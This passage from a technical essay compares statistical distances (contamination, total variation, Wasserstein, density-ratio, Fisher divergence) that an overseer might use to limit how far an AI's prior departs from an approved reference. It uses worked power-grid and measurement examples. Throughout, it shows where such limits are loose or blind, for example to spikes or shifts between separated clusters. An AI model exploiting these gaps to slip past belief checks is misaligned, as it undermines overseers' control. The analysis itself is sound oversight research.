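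### The range of a posterior probability

An overseer usually cares more about what the AI will believe after seeing some evidence. Huber gave a short derivation of how far a posterior probability can range when any contaminant is allowed.

Let Z be the evidence term under the reference and p the reference's posterior probability of some event E. The reference part of the mixture contributes (1 − ε)Zp to the support for E and (1 − ε)Z to the total. The contaminant adds ε times its own average likelihood. To make E as probable as possible, all of the contaminant should support E, because anything it adds outside E increases only the total. It should also support E as strongly as it can, because adding the same amount to the top and bottom of a fraction below 1 raises the fraction, and a larger amount raises it more. The worst contaminant therefore puts all its probability on one point, where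 the likelihood is highest inside E. Call that likelihood a. To make E as improbable as possible, the contaminant goes where the likelihood is highest outside E. Call that b. Then

highest posterior = [(1 − ε)Zp + εa] / [(1 − ε)Z + εa]

lowest posterior = (1 − ε)Zp / [(1 − ε)Z + εb]

If the highest likelihood lies just over the boundary of E, the contaminant can be placed arbitrarily close to it. *Bayes' Theorem for Choquet Capacities* (Wasserman and Kadane, 1990) proves a more general result that gives posterior bounds for several of the sets of priors used in robust Bayesian work.

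Suppose an AI estimates an unknown quantity θ from one measurement x. The measurement error is normally distributed with variance 1, and the reference prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The overseer allows ε = 0.1.

If x = 1, the reference gives a probability of 0.79 that θ is above 0. Z is 0.489. The likelihood peaks at θ = 1, which is inside the event, so a is 1. Outside the event the best available point is θ = 0, where the likelihood is 0.607. The formulas give

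highest: (0.349 + 0.1) / (0.440 + 0.1) = 0.83

lowest: 0.349 / (0.440 + 0.061) = 0.70

Now suppose x = 4 and the question is whether θ is above 3. Under the reference prior, the probability is 0.34. The values of a and b are unchanged, but Z has fallen to 0.040, so the posterior can lie anywhere from 0.13 to 0.83. An AI that met the overseer's limit could be fairly sure either that θ is above 3 or that it is not.

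The range widens because Z multiplies only the reference's part of the mixture. Under the reference, a measurement at least as far from zero as 4 has only about a 2% probability, so Z is small when x = 4. A contaminant concentrated at θ = 4 makes that measurement much more likely. With 10% of the prior weight, a contaminant at the peak of the likelihood ends up with about 19% of the posterior weight when x = 1 and 73% when x = 4. A small ε therefore sets only a loose limit on the posterior when the evidence is improbable under the reference.

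Surprising data widen only some ranges. With x = 4, the probability that θ is above 0 stays between 0.9985 and 0.9999 for every prior in the neighbourhood, because no value of θ below 0 fits the measurement well. A range widens when each answer to a question includes a hypothesis that fits the data much better than the reference does.

A total variation limit allows wider ranges than a contamination limit of the same size, because it lets the AI take probability specifically from the hypotheses that fit the data best.

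| Measurement and question | Reference | Contamination, ε = 0.1 | TV limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, is θ above 0? | 0.79 | 0.70 to 0.83 | 0.64 to 0.91 |
| x = 4, is θ above 3? | 0.34 | 0.13 to 0.83 | 0 to 0.96 |

The zero in the last row again comes from AI C. The reference prior gives only a 1.7% chance that θ is above 3. A TV limit of 0.1 lets the AI set that chance to zero, and then no measurement can raise it.

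### Are arbitrary contaminants absurd?

An obvious objection is that nobody holds the priors that produce these extremes. For example, no one would sincerely put a tenth of their probability at exactly θ = 4, as if they already knew the measurement. Ruggeri counts the neighbourhood with all possible contaminants among the "useless classes" whose ranges are easy to compute, and he reproduces supporting calculations by Shyamalkumar. In these calculations, the reference prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the measurement error also has variance 1, and ε is 0.1. The figures are posterior means, the AI's best estimates of θ.

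| Measurement | Reference | Any contaminant | Symmetric contaminant with one peak, at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.93 to 1.45 | 0.97 to 1.12 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.85 to 4.48 | 1.96 to 3.34 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.61 to 8.48 | 2.87 to 5.87 |

After a measurement of 6, some prior in the unrestricted neighbourhood gives an estimate of 8.48. An AI with this prior would start with beliefs close to an approved prior centred on zero, measure 6, and conclude that the true value was well above 6. An overseer seems to have little reason to plan for such a case.

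Berger and Berliner answered this in 1986 by restricting the contaminant's shape. Besides the class of all contaminants, they studied symmetric unimodal (single-peaked) contaminants, and contaminants that leave the whole prior unimodal. Sivaganesan and Berger (1989), in *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*, then worked out the ranges of posterior means, variances and probabilities for unimodal contaminants, with and without symmetry. If the prior peaks at 0, a contaminant of this kind can add probability near 4 only by also adding some to the values in between, so it cannot put a spike at 4.

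The restriction can greatly narrow the range of posterior probabilities. Sivaganesan uses the same set-up as the worked example, with a reference variance of 2 and ε = 0.1, and requires the whole prior to keep its single peak at zero. He calculates how far the posterior probability of the reference's 95% interval can move. For x = 1, it stays between 94.5% and 95.1%, compared with 86% to 96% under the formula for arbitrary contaminants. For x = 3, it ranges from 86% to 96%, compared with 55% to 97% under that formula.

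His other examples are closer to everyday use. A child scores 115 on an intelligence test whose errors have a standard deviation of 10, in a population with mean 100 and standard deviation 15. Under the reference prior, the probability that the child's true score is above 100 is 0.89. With single-peaked priors that also keep their median at 100, the probability ranges from 0.89 to 0.91. Arbitrary contaminants would widen the range to 0.82 to 0.92.

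Berger and Berliner spent more of their paper on a different problem, how to pick one good prior from the neighbourhood once the data are in. They choose the prior that gave the observed data the highest probability. If any contaminant is allowed, that prior has a spike at the peak of the likelihood, and in the example with x = 4, one measurement leaves someone 73% certain that θ is exactly 4. If the prior must have a single peak, the chosen prior is much more moderate. As Sivaganesan restates their theorem, it equals (1 − ε) times the reference everywhere except on one interval, where it is flat. An overseer might use this method to revise a reference prior that keeps producing surprises, but letting the AI do so for itself without the single-peak requirement would be unwise.

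Restricting the shape doesn't remove the effect of surprising data. In Shyamalkumar's figures, it cuts the width of the range by about 70% for a measurement of 2 but only by about half for 4 and 6. Some of the remaining width reflects honest disagreement. Ruggeri repeats an example of Berger's in which an expert says that θ is equally likely to be above or below 0, has a 50% chance of lying between −1 and 1, and has a symmetric prior with one peak. A normal prior and a Cauchy prior, which has much heavier tails, fit that description equally well, and neither is absurd. After a measurement of 1, the normal prior gives an estimate of 0.69 and the Cauchy prior gives 0.52. After a measurement of 10, the estimates are 6.87 and 9.80.

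The likelihood can matter even more than the prior. Shyamalkumar repeated his calculation with Cauchy measurement errors instead of normal ones, which made an extreme reading more likely to be a bad measurement. For a measurement of 6 and single-peaked contaminants, the range of estimates became 0.33 to 2.88, which barely overlaps the 2.87 to 5.87 in the table. An overseer who limits only the AI's prior does not limit disagreement that comes from the likelihood.

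### Where to allow the doubt

Another way to restrict the contaminant is to fix some of its probabilities. Moreno, Martinez and Cano (1996), in *Local Robustness and Influence for Contamination Classes of Prior Distributions*, take the reference with variance 2, which puts a quarter of its probability below −0.954, half between −0.954 and 0.954, and a quarter above. They require every contaminant to match those three probabilities. With ε = 0.2 and a measurement of 1, the probability that θ is below zero can then vary by 0.14, compared with 0.26 without the requirement.

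They also work out which interval causes most of the variation. For measurements between 0 and 1.5, it is the middle one. Splitting that interval at zero and fixing the probability of each half reduces the variation from 0.14 to 0.08. Dividing the outer intervals further, however finely, would not have reduced it at all. An overseer with limited time can use this result to identify the part of the reference that most needs care, although the answer depends on the measurement and the question.

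Their main proposal is to let ε vary. They argue that people are usually less sure of the tails of a prior than of its body, and suggest an ε that rises from about 0.1 in the body to 0.4 in the tails. This makes sense for a statistician describing doubt about their own prior, but it could be the wrong way round for an overseer. Disasters are often in the tails, and the fact that nobody knows the right probability for a rare disaster is a poor reason to give an AI more freedom to choose its own. An overseer could use the same mathematics with a small ε in the tails and a larger one in the body.

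Single-peaked shape restrictions apply only partly to oversight. The hypotheses must have a natural order, and even then the restriction may not exclude what the overseer fears. If the power-grid hypotheses are ordered by damage, the reference falls steadily from "safe" to "disaster". The priors of A, B and C do too, so a rule that the prior must keep falling rejects none of them. With ε = 0.1 and no restriction on shape, an AI could give disaster a probability as high as 0.100, and the rule lowers that limit only to 0.095.

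There is also less reason to assume that an AI's contaminant has a sensible shape. Statisticians exclude spikes because no thoughtful person would hold them, but training could leave an AI unreasonably certain about one thing, so an overseer who wants to exclude spikes has to check for them. This is easy when the weights are explicit, because the auditor can recover the contaminant by subtraction. The charge of absurd pessimism then no longer applies, because the auditor is examining the AI's actual contaminant.

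## The case for Wasserstein distance

Suppose the approved prior puts all its probability on a component failing in 30.0% of tests, and the AI is certain that the rate is 30.1%. These beliefs would lead to nearly the same predictions and decisions. But each gives zero probability to the other's rate, so the TV distance is 1, the contamination ε is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite in both directions. An AI that was certain of 90% would get the same scores.

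Wasserstein distance takes into account how alike the hypotheses are, whereas TV, contamination and KL compare the probabilities of each hypothesis separately. If the ground metric is the difference in failure rate, the first AI is 0.001 from the reference and the second is 0.6. Sprungk (2020), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, sees this as the main advantage of Wasserstein distance, because the distance between two such point masses shrinks to zero as the points draw together.

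The problem also affects priors that are merely confident. *Gaussian Word Embedding with a Wasserstein Distance Loss* (2018) compares two normal distributions with means δ apart and variance δ³ each. As δ shrinks, both distributions concentrate at the same point, but their KL divergence, 1/(2δ), grows without limit. At δ = 0.01, the KL divergence is 50 nats and the Wasserstein distance is 0.01.

### The distance between two normal priors

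For normal distributions, statisticians often use a version called W2, the square root of the least average squared distance that probability must travel. For a single quantity with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it has a simple formula:

W2 = √[(μ_P − μ_R)² + (σ_P − σ_R)²]

With several quantities, the means become a vector m and the variances become a covariance matrix C. The formula is then

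W2² = |m_P − m_R|² + tr[C_P + C_R − 2(C_R^½ C_P C_R^½)^½]

where tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix.

Mikhaeil and Green (2025), in *Quantifying How Much Has Been Learned from a Research Study*, use W2 to measure how far a study moves a research community's beliefs. In one example, the prior for the effect of lawn signs on a candidate's vote share has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The first of four experiments changes these to 2.2 and 1.6, a W2 distance of about 4.0 percentage points. They compare a prior with a posterior, but the formula works equally well for an AI's prior and a reference, and an overseer may find percentage points easier to judge than nats.

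### Priors over functions

In many systems, each hypothesis is a whole function, such as one way electricity demand might depend on temperature. A common prior over functions is the Gaussian process, under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Two Gaussian priors either give zero probability to exactly the same events or are mutually singular, meaning that some event has probability 1 under one prior and 0 under the other. This is the Feldman–Hájek theorem, which *Entropic regularization of Wasserstein distance between infinite-dimensional Gaussian measures and Gaussian processes* (2020) restates. Mutually singular priors have a TV distance of 1 and an infinite KL divergence.

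A small change is often enough to make two priors singular. In Sprungk's example, the Matérn family, a popular class of Gaussian priors, any change to the overall scale does this. A random function from such a prior is a sum of infinitely many fixed waves with independent normal coefficients. If the AI's prior makes every coefficient's standard deviation 1% larger than the reference does, each coefficient adds only about 0.0001 nats to the KL divergence. But a thousand coefficients add 0.1 nats, a million add 100, and infinitely many make the divergence infinite. The W2 distance between the same two priors is only 1% of the function's typical size.

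*Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) uses Wasserstein distance for this reason, noting that KL can be infinite even for harmless-looking priors. The infinity comes from comparing the functions at infinitely many inputs. If the overseer checks demand at only 50 temperatures, the KL divergence between the same two priors is 0.005 nats, which is a sensible value. But it doubles if the overseer checks 100 temperatures, so a KL limit on functions means little until somebody specifies the inputs.

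### A bound on every smooth quantity

TV bounds the change in any loss with a known range. Wasserstein distance gives a similar guarantee for any loss that changes gradually from one hypothesis to the next. The result behind it is Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, which Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove in their survey of the field:

W = the largest value of [average of f under P − average of f under R]

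Here W is the original Wasserstein distance, and f can be any function that changes by at most 1 per unit of ground distance. When probability moves from one hypothesis to another, the value of f at its location changes by no more than the distance it travels, so the average change in f is no more than the average distance travelled. The other half of the result, that some f reaches this limit, is harder to prove.

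If a loss changes by at most K per unit of ground distance, it follows that

change in expected loss ≤ K × W

In the power-grid example, the ground metric is the difference in damage, so K is 1 for damage and the bound is exact. The expected damage differs from the reference by 0.05 for AI A, 10 for B and 0.1 for C. An overseer who wants expected damage to stay within 1 unit of the reference can set the Wasserstein limit at 1, which rejects B and accepts A. The TV limit that gave the same guarantee also rejected A. The Wasserstein distance also bounds changes in other expected costs. If repairs cost at most $2 per unit of damage, A's prior changes the expected repair bill by at most 10 cents.

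Wasserstein distance also handles the heavy tails that were a problem for KL. If the ground metric is the difference in loss, a prior with infinite expected loss is infinitely far from a reference with finite expected loss, so any finite limit on the distance excludes that prior.

The guarantee fails for quantities that change abruptly. Suppose a transformer burns out if the load goes above 500 megawatts. The reference is certain that the load will peak at 500.1, and the AI is certain that it will peak at 499.9. The Wasserstein distance between them is only 0.2, but the reference implies that the transformer will certainly burn out and the AI's belief implies that it certainly will not. TV would detect this disagreement. An overseer who is mainly worried about a sharp threshold therefore needs either TV or a ground metric that assigns a large distance between values on opposite sides of the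 threshold.

The bound does not cover squared error either, because squared error gets steeper without limit. Mikhaeil and Green rely on a related theorem for W2 that covers any continuous loss that grows no faster than the square of the distance. If two priors are close enough in W2, the expected loss of a decision is nearly the same under both. They see this as the main reason to use the measure, since a research community will use its beliefs for many decisions that nobody can list in advance. An overseer is in much the same position, although the theorem does not specify how close the priors must be.

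### Finding the worst prior

Distributionally robust optimization looks for the decision with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in a neighbourhood. The search for that worst distribution looks hopeless at first, because there are infinitely many candidates. The solution is to put a price λ on each unit of distance that probability moves. Each piece of probability then has its own small problem, which is to find the hypothesis where the loss minus the cost of getting there is highest. For any prior P within a distance r of the reference,

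expected loss under P ≤ λr + Σ R(g) × max over h of [L(h) − λ d(g, h)]

where d(g, h) is the ground distance between hypotheses g and h. This holds because the total charge for moving is at most λr. Under mild conditions, the right price turns the bound into the exact worst case, so the search comes down to one number, as it did for KL.

For the power grid with a distance limit of 1, the right penalty per unit of distance is 1. At that rate, moving probability to a more harmful hypothesis adds exactly as much penalty as expected damage. The highest expected damage is therefore 1 more than under the reference, or about 1.2. An AI reaches this maximum by moving 0.001 of probability from "safe" to "disaster", which makes disaster 11 times as likely as under the reference.

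*Bridging Bayesian and Minimax Mean Square Error Estimation* (Nguyen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2019) applies the method directly to priors. A statistician chooses a rule for estimating an unknown quantity from a noisy measurement, and an imaginary adversary chooses the prior from a W2 neighbourhood of a reference. The adversary can also alter the distribution of the noise, within a separate limit. If the reference distributions are normal, the adversary's best choice is also normal, and the statistician's best rule is a straight-line function of the measurement. Both come from solving a convex optimization problem, which computers can do reliably.

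In the earlier measurement example, the prior variance is 2 and the error variance is 1, so without an adversary the best estimate is 0.667 times the measurement. If the adversary can move the prior by up to 0.1 in W2 but cannot change the noise, the worst prior still has mean 0, but its standard deviation rises from 1.41 to 1.51. The best estimate is then 0.696 times the measurement, so a measurement of 4 gives an estimate of 2.79 instead of 2.67. The expected squared error is at most 0.696 for every prior within the limit, compared with 0.667 under the reference. As the limit grows, the estimate relies less on the prior and approaches the measurement itself.

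That guarantee is an average over measurements not yet seen. *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (Sprungk, Cvetković and Lie, 2025) shows that when the evidence is informative, nearby priors can lead to posteriors that are much further apart.

Kuhn and colleagues trace Wasserstein-type neighbourhoods to a 2007 study of investment portfolios with a finite number of outcomes, and credit two papers from 2018 with exact convex versions of the problem for continuous outcomes. For many linear prediction models, including logistic regression, the worst case is now known to be exactly the expected loss plus K times the radius. Computing the distance itself is routine for a short list of explicit weights, but it can still be very hard, and computing W2 between a continuous distribution and one with only two points is already intractable in general. A partial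 remedy is to put the means and covariances of any two distributions into the formula for normal priors. The result is never more than the true W2, so the AI has failed if it exceeds the limit.

### Training a network towards a chosen prior

A Bayesian neural network has an explicit prior over its weights, which implies a prior over functions that can't be read directly from the weights. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) uses Wasserstein distance to bring this implied prior close to a chosen Gaussian process. The method draws random functions from both priors and records their values at a set of inputs. It then trains a second network to approximate the function f in Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality that best separates the two sets of samples. It adjusts the prior over the weights to reduce the estimated distance, then repeats these steps.

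Wasserstein distance needs only samples, whereas KL also requires the entropy of the network's distribution, which is difficult to estimate. Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, report that KL and other standard measures failed when used to match a network's prior to a reference prior. They instead used the W2 formula for normal distributions, with means and covariances estimated from 512 samples of each prior. They also trained the function that each neuron applies to its input, which gave a good match with a single wide hidden layer. This is close to what an overseer would do to enforce a constraint, but the networks were small and had explicit priors over their weights, which ordinary language models lack.

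For language models, the evidence concerns outputs. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model describing a picture of a small cat. If the original model would say "cat", a retrained model that says "kitten" has changed less than one that says "table", but KL does not capture that difference. The paper replaces the usual KL penalty in training with a Wasserstein penalty based on distances between the model's internal representations of words. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to the KL-trained model's in about 61% of comparisons on summaries and 62% on dialogue. Because these results measure the quality of answers, they support using Wasserstein distance on beliefs only indirectly.

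### Who chooses the ground metric?

Someone has to decide how far apart the hypotheses are, and that choice can affect how the AIs rank. Suppose the overseer learns that a disaster on the power grid would cause 10 units of damage, not 1,000. The three AIs' priors stay the same, but their distances from the reference change.

| Damage in a disaster | AI A | AI B | AI C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.1 |
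| 10 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

C was twice as far from the reference as A and is now fifty times closer. With a limit of 0.07, the overseer would have accepted only A before the change and would now also accept C. If the damage fell below 5, A would become the furthest of the three.

The choice of scale also matters. Failure rates of 50% and 51% are further apart than 0.1% and 0.2% if we subtract them, but on a logarithmic scale the second pair is 35 times as far apart as the first. *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (2020) gives an example in which the distance between a prior and its posterior shrinks to zero under one metric but not under another. It points out that KL avoids this problem, and suggests comparing functions instead of weights, because the data then determine the units. Mikhaeil and Green accept that their measure depends on units and suggest dividing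 it by the prior's standard deviation. This corrects for a switch from metres to feet, but not for a switch to a logarithmic scale.

The overseer should want to choose the ground metric, because a metric based on harm builds the overseer's concerns into the measure. A disaster that does a hundredth of the damage is less reason to worry about B. Using TV also involves this choice. TV equals Wasserstein distance when every pair of different hypotheses is one unit apart, so an overseer who uses it has in effect decided that mistaking "safe" for "minor harm" is as serious as mistaking it for "disaster". The exact metric may not matter much in practice. When Na and colleagues switched to another common way of measuring distance between words, their model's win rate on summaries changed from 61% to 64%, which is within the margin of error.

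The reply works best when the overseer can estimate the harm under each hypothesis. It is weaker for hypotheses such as "the sensor is broken" and "the operator is lying", which have no obvious distance between them.

### Hypotheses outside the reference

A Wasserstein limit also lets the AI assign probability to hypotheses that have zero probability under the reference. If a regional blackout with 2,000 units of damage has zero probability under the reference, a limit of 1 lets the AI give it a probability of 0.0005. A finite limit on KL(AI from reference) would forbid this. This freedom is useful in distributionally robust optimization because the reference is usually a record of past data, and the future rarely repeats it exactly. It also helps an overseer who failed to think of a hypothesis, but not one who excluded it on purpose.

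The danger is greatest when the excluded hypothesis is close to an accepted one. Take the hypothesis that the change is safe but the alarm always goes off. Its damage is 0, the same as for "safe", so an AI could move all 0.90 of its probability on "safe" to this hypothesis at a Wasserstein distance of zero. After an alarm, the reference gives a probability of 0.64 that the change is safe, but this AI would give 0.95. The overseer can prevent this by listing the hypotheses that the AI may consider, or by using a ground metric that also counts differences in what the hypotheses predict.

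## The case for density ratios and score-based measures

Updating on evidence can change every distance discussed so far. AI B starts at a TV distance of 0.01 from the reference, but after one alarm the distance is 0.067, even though B and the reference saw the same alarm and interpreted it the same way. An overseer who set a limit of 0.05 would have to say whether the limit applied before or after the alarm. The overseer doesn't face this choice with the density ratio distance, because Bayes' rule leaves it unchanged.

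### A distance that Bayes' rule preserves

To calculate the distance, divide the AI's probability for each hypothesis by the reference's, then take the logarithm of the largest ratio divided by the smallest:

D = ln [largest P(h)/R(h) ÷ smallest P(h)/R(h)]

For B, the ratios are 0.989, 1 and 101, so D is 4.63. For A, D is 0.46. For C, D is infinite because the smallest ratio is zero. Without the logarithm, D would be the largest factor by which the AI and the reference disagree about the odds of one hypothesis against another. For example, B's odds of disaster against safety are 102 times the reference's.

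Suppose the AI and the reference share the same likelihoods and see the same evidence x. Their evidence terms are Z_P and Z_R. Bayes' rule then gives

P(h | x) / R(h | x) = [P(h) / R(h)] × [Z_R / Z_P]

The likelihood has cancelled, and Z_R / Z_P is the same for every hypothesis, so it multiplies the largest and smallest ratios by the same amount and D doesn't change. After an alarm, B's ratios are 0.929, 0.940 and 94.9, and the largest is still 102 times the smallest.

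The proof assumes that the evidence doesn't rule out any hypothesis. In the power-grid example, disaster always sets off the alarm, so a silent alarm would rule out disaster. B's distance would then fall to 0.011 and C's to 0.0001, while A's would stay at 0.46. Evidence that rules out hypotheses can reduce the distance but never increase it.

DeRobertis and Hartigan (1981), in *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures*, built a class of priors with this property. The analyst sets a lower and an upper limit on each hypothesis's weight and accepts any weights between them, whether or not they add up to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies both limits by the likelihood, so the posterior weights lie in an interval of the same kind. If the lower limits are the reference probabilities and the upper limits are twice those, the accepted priors, once rescaled to add up to 1, are exactly those with D of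 at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

That limit accepts A and rejects B and C. It keeps the probability of disaster between half and twice the reference value, TV below 0.18, and KL below 0.70 nats in both directions. These bounds also hold for the posteriors, however surprising the evidence. In the earlier measurement example with x = 4, a density ratio limit of ln 2 keeps the probability that θ is above 3 between 0.20 and 0.51, compared with 0.13 to 0.83 under a contamination limit of 0.1.

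Data can shrink the distance only by ruling out hypotheses, but the estimates can still converge. DeRobertis and Hartigan show that, with a lot of data, the possible posterior estimates of a quantity lie within a fixed number of posterior standard deviations of a central value. That number is about 0.28 when the distance limit is ln 2 and the posterior is roughly normal. The range of possible estimates therefore shrinks as the posterior narrows.

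Auditors might also find the invariance useful. If they can read an AI's current weights and know what evidence it has seen, they can update the reference on the same evidence and compare the two posteriors. As long as the evidence has ruled nothing out, the distance between them equals the distance between the original priors.

### The price of controlling every ratio

A limit on D applies to every hypothesis, however improbable or unimportant. If the reference gives a harmless hypothesis a probability of one in a billion and the AI gives it one in ten million, D is 4.6, about the same as for B. An auditor would have to check that ratio even though a sample of realistic size is unlikely to contain the hypothesis.

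For continuous quantities, D is often infinite even between priors that nearly everyone would call identical. Take two normal priors with standard deviation 1 and means of 0 and 0.01. Their TV distance is 0.004. The log of their density ratio is a straight line with a slope of 0.01, so it changes by only 0.1 between −5 and 5, where almost all the probability lies. But the line is unbounded, so D is infinite. Smith and Rigat (2011), in *Isoseparation and robustness in parametric Bayesian inference*, show that this usually happens with any two different members of a standard family such as the normal, however close their parameters.

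Sedighi, Hosseinian-Far and Daneshkhah (2021), in *Measuring local sensitivity in Bayesian inference using a new class of metrics*, similarly criticize a metric that compares two distributions within every possible event. It requires proportionate closeness in the tails, and they think it unrealistic to expect anyone to be that certain about very improbable events. An overseer who worries about the tails would still need to decide which of them matter.

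### Comparing ratios within small regions

Smith and Rigat keep the density ratio formula but apply it only within a small region, usually a ball around one value of the unknown quantity. The likelihood cancels there for the same reason as before, so Bayes' rule preserves these local distances too. For the two normal priors above, the local distance within 0.01 of any point is 0.0002. If their means were five standard deviations apart, TV would be 0.99, but the local distance would still be only 0.1.

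Calling those two priors close seems perverse, but data usually concentrate the posterior in a small region, and then only the priors' shapes within that region matter much. Gustafson and Wasserman had found that the TV distance between posteriors can grow without limit relative to the TV distance between priors. Smith and Rigat reply that the prior TV has almost no bearing on the posterior TV. Let q be the reference's posterior probability for some region, and let D_local be the density ratio distance within it. Their theorem, adjusted to the definition of TV used here, is

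TV between posteriors ≤ ½ q [exp(D_local) − 1] + (1 − q) [exp(D) − 1]

The first term is small if the priors have similar shapes within the region, and the second is small if the posterior has little probability outside it. For example, suppose the reference and the AI have Cauchy priors of width 1, centred on 0 and 1. Their TV distance is 0.30 and D is 1.9. If the data narrow the reference's posterior to roughly a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, a region extending four standard deviations either side of the posterior's centre gives a bound of about 0.07, wherever the centre is. With a standard deviation of 0.001, the bound is about 0.007.

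Smith and Rigat set three conditions for this convergence:

- The AI and the reference must share the same likelihoods. If they don't, more data will typically drive their posteriors apart.
- The reference's posterior must concentrate in a small region. If that region drifts off into the tails, the two priors must have comparable tails.
- The two priors must be comparably smooth. An AI with a tenth of its probability at exactly θ = 4 would fail this test near 4.

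The likelihoods do not have to be correct. If they are wrong, both posteriors may settle on the same wrong answer.

When D is infinite, the theorem as written gives no useful bound, but two weaker conditions can replace the requirement that D be finite. The AI's prior density must never exceed some fixed multiple a of the reference's, and the reference must not have predicted the data more than b times as well as the AI's prior did. The factor exp(D) − 1 then becomes 1 + ab. For a to be finite, the reference must have tails at least as heavy as those of the AI's prior, which is a good reason for an overseer to approve a heavy-tailed reference.

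Smith and Rigat tested their bounds on minute-by-minute glucose readings from a patient with diabetes, comparing a prior suited to a healthy person with one suited to a diabetic. Their model gradually discounts earlier information by raising the density of its current beliefs to a power between 0 and 1 before each new reading. This multiplies every density ratio distance by that power. With low powers, the bound on the TV distance between the two posteriors fell to practically zero after about ten readings. With powers below 0.7 this took roughly two hours, and with powers above 0.95 it had not happened after all 855 readings.

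Sedighi and colleagues proposed a related metric, the largest TV distance between the two priors, either overall or after conditioning on any one of many small balls. They proved that if the priors and the likelihood are smooth, priors that are close on this metric give close posteriors.

The local approach suits an AI that estimates a continuous quantity from plenty of data. It is much less useful for the power grid, where the AI must judge a change after a single alarm. Discrete hypotheses such as "safe" and "disaster" also have no small region around them. A region containing only one hypothesis always gives a distance of zero, and a region containing all three gives the original D.

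### Comparing the slopes of log densities

A density ratio that varies gently has a logarithm with a shallow slope. The Fisher divergence measures that slope directly. The slope of a log density is called its **score**, and the divergence is the average squared difference between two scores:

FD = average over R of [slope of ln R(θ) − slope of ln P(θ)]²

With several unknown quantities, the measure adds up the squared differences in each direction. *A computationally-tractable measure of global sensitivity for sampling-based Bayesian inference* (Odnoblyudova, Dellaporta and Briol, 2026) proposes using it to quantify how far a posterior moves when someone changes the prior or the likelihood. The proposal was meant for analysts checking their own choices, but the same formula can compare the posteriors that follow from an AI's prior and an approved one.

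Its main advantage is that nobody has to calculate Z, which is often the hardest part of Bayesian inference. The log of a posterior density is

ln prior(θ) + ln likelihood(θ) − ln Z

Z doesn't depend on θ, so it adds nothing to the slope. If the AI and the reference share the same likelihood, the likelihood's slope cancels. This leaves the difference between the slopes of the two priors, averaged over the reference's posterior. Evidence therefore changes how much each value of θ counts in the average, but not the difference at that value.

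In the measurement example, suppose the AI's prior has mean 0, like the reference, but a variance of 1 instead of 2. The slope at θ is −θ/2 for the reference and −θ for the AI, so the divergence is the average of their squared difference, θ²/4. It is 0.5 before any measurement, 0.28 after a measurement of 1 and 1.94 after a measurement of 4. The AI's overconfidence matters most when the measurement is far from zero. If the AI's prior instead had the same variance as the reference but a different mean, the slopes would differ by a constant, and no measurement would change the divergence.

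The Fisher divergence is an average over the reference's posterior, so one set of samples from that posterior is enough to compare it with any number of alternatives. The analyst evaluates each alternative's slope at the same points, whereas KL and Wasserstein estimates usually require new samples from every alternative posterior. The sampling error of the Fisher divergence also shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, regardless of the number of unknowns. In a test with normal distributions, Odnoblyudova and colleagues found that their KL estimates had not converged with 5,000 samples in 25 or 100 dimensions.

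Under some conditions, a small Fisher divergence guarantees that other distances are small. A constant times the square root of the divergence bounds both TV and Wasserstein distance if the log densities of all the alternative posteriors curve downwards in the tails at least as strongly as some fixed bell curve, and if those posteriors are neither extremely high nor close to zero near the centre. A bound on KL(reference from AI) requires that curvature everywhere. After the measurement of 4 in the example above, W2 is 0.68 against a bound of 0.70, and KL is 0.47 nats against a bound of 0.49. Student t, Laplace and gamma distributions fail the tail condition, so the guarantee does not cover many of the heavy-tailed posteriors that robust statisticians prefer.

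The Fisher–Rao distance has a similar name but is a different measure. *Bayesian Sensitivity Analysis with Fisher-Rao Metric* (Kurtek and Bharath, 2014) defines it as the angle between the square roots of two densities. It is symmetric, never exceeds π/2 and does not depend on how the hypotheses are scaled. It also works on lists, where it gives 0.076 for A, 0.091 for B and 0.010 for C, so like TV it scores C as nearly perfect.

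### What the Fisher divergence finds and misses

Odnoblyudova and colleagues tested their method on 62 June temperatures from Kilpisjärvi in Finland, using a model that predicts each year from the previous five. They varied the priors on all seven parameters within set limits and searched for the combination furthest from the reference. For common families of priors, including the normal, the divergence is a bowl-shaped quadratic function of suitably chosen parameters, so if the limits form a box, the highest value is at a corner. This made the search hundreds of times faster than drawing the posterior samples, which took 15 seconds. The prior on the size of the random noise contributed most to the divergence, about 16%. But the combination furthest from the reference barely changed the model's predictions, so a large Fisher divergence may have little practical effect. The researchers accept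 that the raw values are hard to interpret and recommend using them for comparisons.

Another experiment used a model of radio signals in a room. The reference prior treated the model's parameters as independent, although physics suggests that some of them are correlated. Checking four alternative correlations by hand would have identified 0.05 as the worst, but a full search found that 0.2 was worse. With the parameters in their original units, the alternative priors violated the conditions that make the Fisher divergence a valid measure, so the researchers had to transform the parameters.

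Like Wasserstein distance, the Fisher divergence depends on the choice of scale. Switching from metres to centimetres divides every slope by 100 and the divergence by 10,000. The divergence also requires smooth densities. A list of hypotheses has no slopes, so the divergence is undefined for A, B and C. Odnoblyudova and colleagues suggest that a version based on ratios could handle lists, but leave it to future work.

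For safety, the most worrying weakness of the Fisher divergence is that it can miss large shifts of probability between well-separated clusters of hypotheses. Suppose a reference prior has two bell curves twenty standard deviations apart, with 99.99% of the probability on the harmless one and 0.01% on the disastrous one. An AI has the same two curves but gives each 50%. Within either curve, the AI's density is a nearly constant multiple of the reference's, so the slopes of their log densities match almost perfectly. The slopes differ only in the gap between the curves, where the reference has almost no probability. The Fisher divergence is therefore below 10^−18, while TV is 0.5 and the density ratio distance is 9.2. Odnoblyudova and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest averaging over a flattened version of the reference's posterior, which would put more weight on the gap.

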